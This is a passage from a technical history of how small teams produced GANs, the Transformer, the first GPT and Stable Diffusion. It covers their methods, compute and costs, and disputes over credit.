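The GAN came first on digits and second on faces, where the gap to the leader is within the margin of error. These scores are rough estimates, because a GAN can produce pictures but cannot be used to calculate directly how probable a given picture is. The team instead placed a small bell curve around each generated sample, added the curves together, and measured how probable the sum made a set of real test pictures. They warned that this estimate varies a good deal and works poorly for data with many dimensions, such as images. They claimed only that their samples were competitive with those of the better existing methods.

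One reviewer recommended acceptance but called the work preliminary, another thought it might not yet be strong enough for the conference, and a third wanted tests on more realistic data. These complaints were reasonable, since the new method roughly tied with the old ones in 2014 and did not bring a leap in image generation like the one AlexNet had brought in image recognition.

### Why training often fails

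Ordinary training reduces a single measure of error, but in a GAN each network's progress changes the problem for the other, and the two can undo each other's work indefinitely. Goodfellow illustrates this with a game in which one player controls a number x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. If both players follow their own gradients continuously, they circle the solution, x = y = 0, forever at the same distance. If they move in steps of finite size, they spiral outward. At a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution doubles about every 140 steps.

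The most common failure in a GAN is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same picture. At any moment, the discriminator rates some picture as most likely to be real, and the generator can get the best score by producing only that picture. A GAN trained on digits might produce only 1s until the discriminator learns to reject them, then switch to 7s, and continue this way without ever covering all ten digits. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, such as many views of the same dog, is common. He called mode collapse probably the most important problem with GANs.

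### Three authors and more and more chips

The method spread widely after November 2015, when Radford, Metz and Chintala published a design known as DCGAN in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. Two of them worked at indico, a small company in Boston, and the third at Facebook. Earlier attempts to build GANs from larger convolutional networks had failed, and the three tried many designs before finding a family that trained reliably.

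In DCGAN (2015), Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala replaced max-pooling with convolutions that learn how to shrink or enlarge the image, and they removed the fully connected hidden layers. They also applied batch normalization, which rescales each unit's inputs to a standard range, to nearly every layer. Without it, deep generators tended to collapse to a single output at the start of training. Using it in every layer also caused instability, so they left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first.

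DCGAN was trained on about three million photographs of bedrooms and produced plausible new bedroom images of 64 by 64 pixels. It was still somewhat unstable when trained for a long time. The team thanked Nvidia for donating a Titan X graphics card.

Three years later, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) described BigGAN, which the team trained at DeepMind on 128 to 512 cores (64 to 256 chips) of Google's third-generation TPUs. Most of the models took one to two days to train. Just using eight times as many pictures per training step raised the previous best Inception Score by 46%. This score goes up when an image classifier recognizes the generated pictures confidently and they cover many categories. For ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, BigGAN raised the record from 52.5 to 166.5, about what real photographs of that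 size get. This match overstates the quality of BigGAN's pictures, since the team could raise the score to 253, well above that of real photographs, by restricting the generator's random inputs, which made the pictures less varied.

Training remained unstable even with more hardware. Settings that had been stable in small models led to sudden collapse in large ones, so Brock and colleagues used copies of the networks saved shortly before the collapse. They could prevent it with a penalty on the discriminator, but at the standard strength the penalty cut the Inception Score by 45%.

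Nvidia's StyleGAN showed that less hardware could still produce strong results on a narrower problem. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained it for about a week on eight V100 data-center GPUs, using 70,000 photographs of faces from Flickr. It generated faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. But that single run doesn't include the experiments needed to develop the model. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) gives unusually complete figures for the next version, StyleGAN2. The whole project used the equivalent of about 51 years of computing on a single GPU and 132 megawatt-hours of electricity, and the final face model accounted for only 0.5% of the electricity.

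DCGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN each had three authors, the same number as AlexNet, but the hardware used for the most impressive results was now inside companies that made the chips.

The delay also matters for misuse, because the 2014 generator could not make convincing fakes. By 2017 Nvidia's researchers were producing fairly convincing faces. By 2018 people worried that GANs would fill the internet with such fakes, and Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting them, told MIT Technology Review that defenders were "in a weak position." After Nvidia published StyleGAN's code and trained networks, anyone could make better faces than those of 2017.

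Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps, have since replaced GANs in most image generation. Goodfellow told Bauman that a large part of the reason was the problem his friends had raised about training a second network inside the loop. GANs are still used for smaller tasks. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports training a DCGAN on pictures of skin lesions in 0.9 hours and StyleGAN2 in 2.8 hours.

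### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Lugano had come close to anticipating AlexNet, says that he had the idea behind GANs in 1990. He points to his work on "artificial curiosity," in which one network generates outputs, another predicts their effects, and one network minimizes the quantity that the other maximizes (Schmidhuber, 2019). He describes a GAN as the special case in which the effect is 1 if the output belongs to a given set, such as the real pictures, and 0 otherwise.

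The argument over the originality of GANs began with predictability minimization (PM), a system Jürgen Schmidhuber developed in the early 1990s. In PM, one network converts data into a set of numbers and another tries to predict each number from the rest. The first network is trained to make the numbers hard to predict, so that each carries separate information. A NIPS reviewer asked whether GANs ran this process in reverse and should perhaps be called "inverse PM." "Generative Adversarial Nets" did not mention PM in its June preprint, but its conference version calls PM the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and lists three differences. A GAN trains through competition alone, while PM uses competition to supplement another task. A GAN's generator passes an entire picture to its opponent, while the networks in PM compete over single numbers. GANs also play a minimax game, in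 which one network raises the quantity that the other lowers, while PM is an ordinary optimization problem.

Schmidhuber rejects the last point, and predictability minimization as he describes it does fit the definition of a minimax game, since one network maximizes what the other minimizes. The other two differences are easier to defend. The 2014 reply does not discuss artificial curiosity, which resembles GANs more closely.

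Schmidhuber has a good claim to the general principle of training two networks against each other, but a much weaker claim to a working image generator. Noise-contrastive estimation, a method published in 2010, had also already used the same formula as V to train a model to tell real data from a fixed source of noise. Goodfellow added the idea of training the noise source too and keeping the result as the generator.

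## The Transformer and the first GPT: small teams inside large companies, 2017–2018

The Transformer is a neural network design for processing text, and nearly all of today's large language models use some form of it. Eight researchers working at Google published it in June 2017. A year later, four people at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, used half of the design to build the first GPT, which began the series that led to ChatGPT. Each team trained its main model on one machine with eight GPUs. These twelve people were doing their jobs, unlike Krizhevsky, who worked in his bedroom, and Goodfellow, who tested his idea at home, so they less obviously belong in a history of small teams.

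### Reading one word at a time

Most of the leading translation programs in 2016 were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it after every word. The most common kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had introduced in 1997.

In *Transformer*, the blog post that presented the new design, Uszkoreit (2017) illustrates one weakness of recurrent networks with a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the." The meaning of "bank" depends on whether the next word is "road" or "river." A recurrent network can connect "bank" to that later word only by carrying information through every word in between, and the more steps this takes, the harder the connection is to learn.

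The other weakness was speed. The calculation for the tenth word cannot start until the ninth is finished, which makes poor use of a GPU. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight, says in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that when a chip multiplies a single list of numbers by a table of weights, it spends 99% of the time fetching the weights from memory. Processing many sentences together lets the chip reuse the weights it has fetched, but memory limits how many sentences it can process at once.

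Translation networks already had a partial remedy called attention, which let them draw on every word of the original sentence while producing each word of the translation. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) reported that a recurrent translator scored about 22 points on a standard test with attention and only 10 to 12 without it. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed keeping attention and removing the recurrence.

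### How attention works

Inside a Transformer, each word is a list of numbers, 512 of them in the standard model. (Strictly, these are tokens, which may be pieces of words.) The network multiplies this list by three tables of weights to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what the word has to offer others, and the value is the information it passes on. Training sets the weights in all three tables. The calculation is then:

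Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each key. Each entry in QKᵀ is a score for one query and one key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each word is the weighted average of all the values.

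Take the phrase "muddy river bank," with invented numbers and d = 4. If the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1), the calculation goes like this:

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (2, 0) |
| river | (0, 2, 1, 2) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (4, 4) |

Suppose the first number in each value relates to water and the second to money, although the numbers in a real network rarely have such tidy meanings. The value for "bank" on its own was evenly split between the two, but the output, a weighted average of about (7.8, 1.0), leans heavily toward water.

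The division by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. In the real model d is 64, and if the entries are random numbers with a variance of 1, a typical score is about 8 in size. A gap of 8 between two scores would give one word about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Training slows down at such extremes, for the same reason it did with the S-shaped functions that AlexNet replaced. Dividing by 8 shrinks the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7.

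Each layer runs eight of these attention calculations in parallel, each with its own weights, and then passes the result for each word through a small fully connected network with ReLUs. The standard model has six layers that process the original sentence and six that produce the translation. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the team added sine and cosine values to the numbers representing each word to mark its position.

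The calculation for "bank" doesn't depend on the result for "river," so the chip can compare all the words in one multiplication of two tables, the kind of work GPUs do best. A recurrent layer needs 50 steps in a row for a 50-word sentence, while an attention layer needs the same small number of steps at any length. Attention also requires less arithmetic on short texts. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) put the work per layer in *Attention Is All You Need* at about n²d for attention and nd² for recurrence, where n is the number of words and d here is the length of each word's list. For 50 words and a list of 512, attention takes about 1.3 million operations and recurrence about 13 million. The advantage disappears at 512 words, and beyond that attention requires more arithmetic than recurrence, because doubling the length of the text quadruples attention's work.

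The Transformer still produces translations one word at a time. It gains speed during training, when the correct translation is available and the program can check the network's predictions for every position at once. To stop the network from copying the answer, the program sets the scores of all later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

### The 2017 experiment

The team tested the design on two standard translation tasks, English–German with 4.5 million sentence pairs and English–French with 36 million. They trained the models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The standard model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours, and the large one, with 213 million, took three and a half days. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks.

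| System | German | French | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
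| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is the more impressive. Even the standard model beat every earlier system, with about a third of the compute used by the least compute-intensive rival in the table. The large model scored another point higher but used slightly more compute than the mixture of experts. In French, it used about a fifth of the compute of the best single-network rival. The French score is uncertain because Vaswani and colleagues give 41.8 in their abstract and table but 41.0 in their discussion. At 41.0, the Transformer would still beat every rival that used a single network but would fall just short of the best ensemble.

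The compute figures are rough too. The team multiplied the training time by an assumed speed of 9.5 trillion FLOP per second per chip, which is close to a P100's peak. For the large model, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives less than half the published figure. That model trained for 300,000 steps of about 25,000 tokens in each language, and each token went through only about half of the network, so the total is roughly 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The team estimated its rivals' compute in a similar way, so the comparisons are probably more reliable than the totals.

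Google's earlier system needed far more hardware. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports training a basic English–French model for about six days on 96 K80 GPUs. Even after adjusting for the K80 being slower than the P100, the older system took six times as much computing as the large Transformer.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training all the models for the Transformer paper, including nearly twenty small variants, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could do that in about 28 hours. The estimate excludes experiments that were left out of the paper, and there were clearly some. The paper's footnote on contributions credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants." Llion Jones recalled at a 2024 NVIDIA event that the team had begun removing parts of the model to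 see how much worse it would perform, and was surprised to find that it improved.

### Pretraining on raw text

Translation models needed sentences paired with their translations, and most other language tasks also needed examples that people had labeled. Unlabeled text is plentiful, and a network can train on it by predicting the next word. To do this well, the network has to learn a lot about grammar and some facts about the world. A developer can then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of labeled examples.

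Before GPT existed, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder made this work well for sorting documents. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) presented their method, ULMFiT, in January 2018. Howard was at fast.ai and the University of San Francisco, and Ruder was at a research center in Galway and a small company in Dublin. They trained an LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target task, and finally trained it to classify that text.

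Others had tried fine-tuning a pretrained language model and found that fine-tuning quickly erased what the network had learned. To prevent this, Howard and Ruder changed the early layers, which hold the most general knowledge, less than the later ones. They trained only the last layer at first, then added the others one at a time, and made the adjustments in each layer 2.6 times smaller than in the layer above. Their method, ULMFiT, cut the error rate by 18 to 24% on most of six standard tests. On movie reviews, it did as well with 100 labeled examples as a model without pretraining did with 1,000. Howard and Ruder released the trained models and wrote that they expected better language models to improve the results further.

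The four people behind GPT were Alec Radford, who had led the work on DCGAN; Karthik Narasimhan; Tim Salimans; and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet. In June 2018 they replaced the LSTM with a Transformer. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* describes a 12-layer network that uses only the half of the Transformer that generates text. They trained it 100 times through a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. To fine-tune it for a task with two inputs, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the inputs with a separator and added a single output layer. Three passes through the labeled examples were usually enough.

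GPT set new records on 9 of 12 tests, often beating systems designed for a single task. It picked the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, up from the previous record of 77.6%, and answered 59.0% of questions from school reading exams correctly, up from 53.3%. It fell short of the record on the other three tests, including a test of logical inference with only 2,490 training examples, where it scored 56.0% against the record of 61.7%.

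A comparison on eight of the tests best shows where the gain came from. The full model averaged 74.7, the same method with an LSTM averaged 69.1, and a Transformer without pretraining averaged 59.9. Pretraining, which two outsiders had just shown to work, contributed more to the first GPT than Google's Transformer did. It added almost 15 points, while using a Transformer instead of an LSTM added less than 6. A bigger LSTM might have come closer, since the one tested had a single layer.

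Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs. OpenAI calls them P600s, almost certainly meaning the much faster Nvidia P6000, since its calculation uses 12 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Assuming the chips ran at 33% of that speed, the total is 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 180 times as much as AlexNet. Estimating from the size of the model and its training data gives a similar total. The books came to about 5 gigabytes of text, or around a billion tokens if a token averages five characters, and 100 passes with 117 million parameters would take 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI listed the month of training as a drawback because many earlier language models had needed only one GPU. It released the trained model so that others could skip this step.

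### What the employers supplied

Both teams were small in headcount and in the hardware used for final training. Eight people did the core work on the Transformer, and four did it on GPT. By comparison, Google's previous translation system had used 96 GPUs, and DeepMind trained BigGAN on at least 64 TPU chips in the same year as GPT. All the training text came from outside the two companies. A student could have trained a small Transformer as soon as the paper came out. *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* (Kaiser, 2017) reports that one trained for a day on a single GPU scored 24.9 in English–German translation, slightly better than Google's 2016 system.

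Coming up with the design first was harder, and Google contributed much more to that than eight chips. It had employed Shazeer since 2000, and he told The Batch that he wasted much of his first few years in deep learning on ideas that could never have run efficiently. An outsider without a salary might not have lasted that long. Shazeer joined the project after hearing colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention. He then proposed scaled attention and running several attention calculations in parallel. He was also first author on the mixture-of-experts paper, which described the best single translation network before the Transformer.

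Tensor2Tensor, the program used for much of the work, was also a group effort. Kaiser lists 13 people in its core team, six of whom are not among the Transformer's eight authors. Vaswani and colleagues say the program greatly improved their results and sped up the research. Another Google group, Britz and colleagues, had just used more than 250,000 GPU-hours to find out which settings matter in recurrent translators. By a rough count, the models in the Transformer paper took 3,300 GPU-hours. The Britz study was public, and the Transformer team cited it, but few universities could have run it.

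OpenAI contributed mostly time and freedom to GPT. Radford compared joining OpenAI to starting a graduate program, according to The Boston Globe (2023), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was "very supportive of him to do whatever he wanted." Radford had already spent part of 2017 on a forerunner of GPT that learned to recognize sentiment by predicting the text of product reviews. Pearce calls this network "GPT-0(ish)" in *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*.

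There is a fair case for counting both the Transformer and the first GPT as the work of small teams, because a well-equipped university laboratory could have done the final training runs. The case against is that the discoveries also depended on salaries, colleagues and failed experiments, which the final runs don't reflect. For the Transformer, the case against seems stronger. Several of the world's best translation researchers worked near one another where it was designed, and it is hard to name a group of outsiders who were close to the same design.

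The first GPT's three main ingredients, the Transformer, pretraining with fine-tuning, and a large collection of books, were all public by early 2018. Howard and Ruder had developed most of the method and described the next step. Four graduate students with a good eight-GPU machine could plausibly have built the first GPT that year, though they would have had trouble building its successors. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with training compute, so the companies that could afford the most compute gained the most from the Transformer.

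### Outgrowing eight GPUs

The first GPT could already do a few tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a movie review, the team added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next, which gave the right answer about 80% of the time. OpenAI noticed that as the model got better at predicting text, it got better at other tasks, and concluded that more compute and data could improve it a lot. Pearce, in *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, argues that the original aim was only to learn useful representations of text, and that the realization that such models could do much more was gradual and "somewhat accidental."

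GPT-2 followed in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* describes a model that wrote coherent paragraphs and could translate, summarize and answer questions at a basic level with no training for those tasks. According to lecture slides named after the first GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the first GPT had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3, which came out in 2020, had 175 billion.

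GPT-2 was still fairly cheap to train. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), says it took 32 of Google's third-generation TPU chips one week and cost about $43,000. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 3,600 times the compute of the first GPT. Shazeer estimated that this much compute would cost on the order of $1 million. The eight GPUs that trained the first GPT in a month would have needed 300 years to train GPT-3. In two years, the work had gone from one machine to a scale that only a few organizations could pay for.

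Better chips and methods have since made it affordable again to train a model at GPT-2's level. In January 2026, Karpathy spent about three hours and $73 training a model on a single machine with eight H100s, and it scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

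## Stable Diffusion: a university method and a rented cluster, 2022

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI, a London startup, released it on August 22, 2022, together with researchers from LMU Munich and from Runway, a New York company that makes video-editing software. OpenAI had introduced a similar generator, DALL-E 2, four months earlier, but people could use it only through OpenAI's servers. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it at home on a good graphics card.

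Five researchers, most of them at German universities, developed latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, using very few chips. Training the public system was a much larger project, which took about 24 days on 256 data-center chips supplied by Stability AI.

### Three small teams before it

Diffusion models make a picture in many small steps with a single network, so they avoid the contest between networks that makes GANs hard to train. The idea came from physics. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) proposed gradually adding random noise to training pictures until only noise remained, and training a network to undo each step. Undoing one small step is far easier than producing a picture from nothing. The four researchers, at Stanford and Berkeley, tried this on several sets of images, including handwritten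 digits, CIFAR-10 and tree bark.

Two researchers at Stanford arrived at a similar method in a different way. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) trained a network to estimate how to change each pixel of a noisy picture to make the picture more probable. They used ten levels of noise. To generate a picture, their program started at the heaviest level and worked down, making 100 small adjustments at each. When they trained with only the lightest level, the program did not produce recognizable pictures, because the network had never been trained on anything as far from a real photograph as the noise the program started from. With all ten levels, the method had an Inception Score of 8.87 on CIFAR-10, just above the 8.80 of the best comparable GAN.

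Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) then showed, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, that the two approaches amount to nearly the same calculation. The three, who worked at Berkeley, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet made high-quality pictures with a diffusion model. They made such pictures mostly by simplifying what the network had to learn.

### Predicting the noise

Ho and colleagues scale every pixel value to between −1 and 1 and add noise over 1,000 steps. The program doesn't have to go through the steps one at a time, because a formula gives the result at any step t directly:

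x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

Here x₀ is the original picture and ε is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the team's settings, the original picture has a weight of about 0.95 after 100 steps, 0.28 after 500 and 0.006 after 1,000.

For each training example, the program picks a picture, a step and some random noise, and mixes them with the formula. The network receives the mixture and the step number, and outputs an estimate of the noise, written ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's parameters. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared error of that estimate:

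L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

When the noise is heavy, a small error in the program's estimate of it causes a large error in the picture. For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.5 and its random number is −1, the mixture at step 500 is 0.28 × 0.5 − 0.96 × 1 = −0.82. The correct output is −1. If the program estimated −0.9 and used that to jump straight back to the original, it would get (−0.82 + 0.96 × 0.9) / 0.28, or about 0.16 instead of 0.5.

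To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. At each step it runs the network to estimate the noise, removes a small part of that estimate, and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. Later steps can correct earlier mistakes.

The simple loss gives less weight than the full mathematical version to the steps with hardly any noise, so training focuses on the harder ones. It improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, as measured by an image classifier, and lower is better. The best comparable GAN scored 3.26.

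Ho and colleagues trained their models on eight cores of Google's third-generation TPUs, which they described as similar to eight V100 GPUs. The CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours to train. The model that generated 256-by-256-pixel pictures of bedrooms trained for 2.4 million steps at 2.2 steps per second, or nearly 13 days. Generating 128 pictures of that size took five minutes because each picture needed 1,000 passes through the network.

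### Compressing the picture first

The computing required grew quickly as others pursued better image quality. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest diffusion models took 150 to 1,000 days on one V100, and that generating 50,000 test pictures took about five days on one A100, Nvidia's next data-center chip.

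Much of this work went into detail too fine for anyone to notice. Ho and colleagues had measured how much information their model used at each stage of generating a CIFAR-10 image. After 900 of the 1,000 steps, the typical error was about 12 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the model had used only 7% of the information. The other 93% reduced the error from 12 to 1.

Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Björn Ommer gave the fine detail to a separate, cheaper network. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that rebuilds it. The training penalized differences that people would notice, and it included a discriminator, borrowed from GANs, to discourage blur. The compressed version of a picture is called its latent. The team then trained a diffusion model on latents instead of pictures. The loss is the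 same as before, with the latent z in place of x:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

To generate a picture, the program runs all the diffusion steps on the small grid and uses the decoder once, at the end. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 picture with three color values per pixel has 786,432 values. Its latent is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each point, or 16,384 values, which is 48 times fewer.

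To find out how much to compress the pictures, the team trained the same basic design at six settings, on one A100, shrinking each side of the picture by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. Factors of 4 to 16 worked best. After 2 million training steps, the factor-8 model had an FID 38 points lower than the uncompressed one. Some of that gap comes from memory limits, since the uncompressed model trained on batches of only 7 pictures and the compressed one on batches of 64. At a factor of 32, quality soon stopped improving because the encoder had thrown away too much information.

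The other addition was a way to steer the image with text. The design uses the Transformer's attention formula, with queries from points in the latent and keys and values from the words of the caption, so each part of the image can draw on the words relevant to it. The program can also estimate the noise twice, once with the caption and once without, and exaggerate the difference. This technique, classifier-free guidance, cut the FID of the team's text-to-image model from 23.3 to 12.6 on a standard set of captions. OpenAI's GLIDE scored 12.2 with about four times as many parameters.

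### What the method cost

The fullest comparison of costs is for ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Model | Training, in V100-days | FID | Pictures per second on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | not given |
| OpenAI's diffusion model on pixels | 962 | 4.59 | 0.07 |
| The same approach with a separate upscaler | 349 | 3.85 | not given |
| Latent diffusion | 271 | 3.60 | 0.4 |

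The second and fourth rows support the usual summary that latent diffusion beat OpenAI's model with less than a third of the compute. But OpenAI had also found that it could save most of the compute by generating a small picture and enlarging it, as the third row shows. Compared with that version, latent diffusion took about 14% less compute to train, including the 29 V100-days for its autoencoder. The gain in speed after training was larger and probably mattered more for a program that people would run at home. On faces, Nvidia's StyleGAN2 did better than latent diffusion, with an FID of 3.8 against 4.98.

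Rombach and colleagues report training each of these latent models on a single A100, except the one for filling in missing parts of pictures, which they trained on eight V100s. They count an A100 as 2.2 times as fast as a V100, so the ImageNet model would have taken 123 days on one A100. The team may have spread its longest runs over several chips, but the total chip time would be the same. At $4 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $12,000. These figures cover only final runs, and the experiments before them surely cost more. The money came from the German economics ministry, through a project on safe AI for automated driving, and from the German Research Foundation.

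By this measure latent diffusion belongs with AlexNet and the first GPT. A university group could afford it, and it came from five people.

### What the public system cost

Training the public system took much more computing. Rombach and Esser wrote the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* for CompVis, Ommer's research group. It lists 32 machines with eight A100 chips each and 150,000 chip-hours on Amazon's cloud service, which is about 24 days if all 256 chips ran at once. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports that Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, put the market price at $600,000. That is $4 per chip-hour, though the company may have paid less.

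An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second for low-precision numbers. If the chips achieved 30% of that, the training compute was:

150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 600 times as much computing as the first GPT used and a sixth as much as GPT-3 used. It is also about 50 times the chip time of the ImageNet model in the university paper. The extra computing allowed training on larger pictures and far more of them. The first public version was trained for about 1.17 million steps of 2,048 pictures each, or 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats.

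Whether Stable Diffusion's training run was modest depends on the comparison. Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had taken about a million A100-hours, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion, but he ran a competing company and OpenAI had published no figure. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a cluster of 4,000 A100s, so the run used about 6% of it. A university group could not normally spend $600,000 on one run, though The Decoder pointed out that many companies could. The model card lists only two developers, Rombach and Esser.

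### What others supplied

Those two people relied on several resources that others had paid for, most visibly Stability AI's chips. The training pictures came from LAION, a nonprofit group of volunteers registered in Germany, which had collected billions of web links to pictures with captions and published the list for anyone to use.

The third resource was CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and released in 2021. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text network, unchanged, to turn a description into numbers. Alec Radford, who had led the work on DCGAN and the first GPT, was first author of the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The paper reports that the largest vision transformer version of CLIP trained for 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs. LAION also used CLIP to discard pictures that did not match their captions,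 and a program built on CLIP selected attractive pictures for the last stages of training, based on ratings from Stable Diffusion's early testers.

The text-to-image model in the university paper learned its own text encoder during training and came close to GLIDE without CLIP's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* therefore goes too far, at least about text encoders, in claiming that the 2022 wave of generative AI would not have happened without CLIP. The university model still benefited from CLIP's filtering, because it trained on an earlier LAION collection. Without any release from OpenAI, a system like Stable Diffusion would probably have arrived later and followed captions less well.

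Unlike an employer's data center, all three resources were available to outsiders. CLIP and LAION were free to everyone, and any company with $600,000 could have rented the chips. Another small team could have done the same thing in 2022, provided someone was willing to pay.

### The dispute over credit

In the launch announcement, Stability AI credited Esser, of Runway, and Rombach, of LMU Munich, with leading the work, supported by the volunteers of EleutherAI and LAION and by its own team. In an interview with Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, Mostaque credited Ommer's laboratory and described his company as "a catalyst in the community."

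Relations worsened in October 2022, when Runway published version 1.5 of the model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts trained models. Stability AI asked the site to remove it. Users on Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* page reported that Mostaque had reversed the request, but one still called Runway's version a "pirated copy." Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* says the dispute turned the two companies from friends into foes.

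In June 2023 Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating several things, including his company's role in the origin of Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) summarizes the article, including Ommer's account that Stability AI joined later, and notes that Mostaque published a rebuttal. Two months later, Stability AI wrote in *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion* that it had "co-released" the model with researchers from LMU Munich and Runway.

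The evidence favors the researchers' claim to the method. Their paper came out in December 2021 with code and trained models, and its acknowledgments list German public funders, not Stability AI. The company has a reasonable claim to share credit for the public system, since the university group would have had a smaller and worse model to offer without the company's chips. Stability AI did not invent Stable Diffusion, but the few academics who did had help in matching OpenAI.

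### The release and its misuse

Stability AI gave the model to about a thousand researchers first and released it to everyone less than two weeks later. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that the main difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming cards had. It made a picture in a few seconds. The Decoder judged that DALL-E 2 still produced better pictures.

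Mostaque described the model as a two-gigabyte file made from 100,000 gigabytes of data. Two gigabytes is around one byte for each picture in the main LAION collection the team used, so the file cannot contain copies of most of them. But it can reproduce some, and the model card reports some memorization of pictures that appeared many times in the data.

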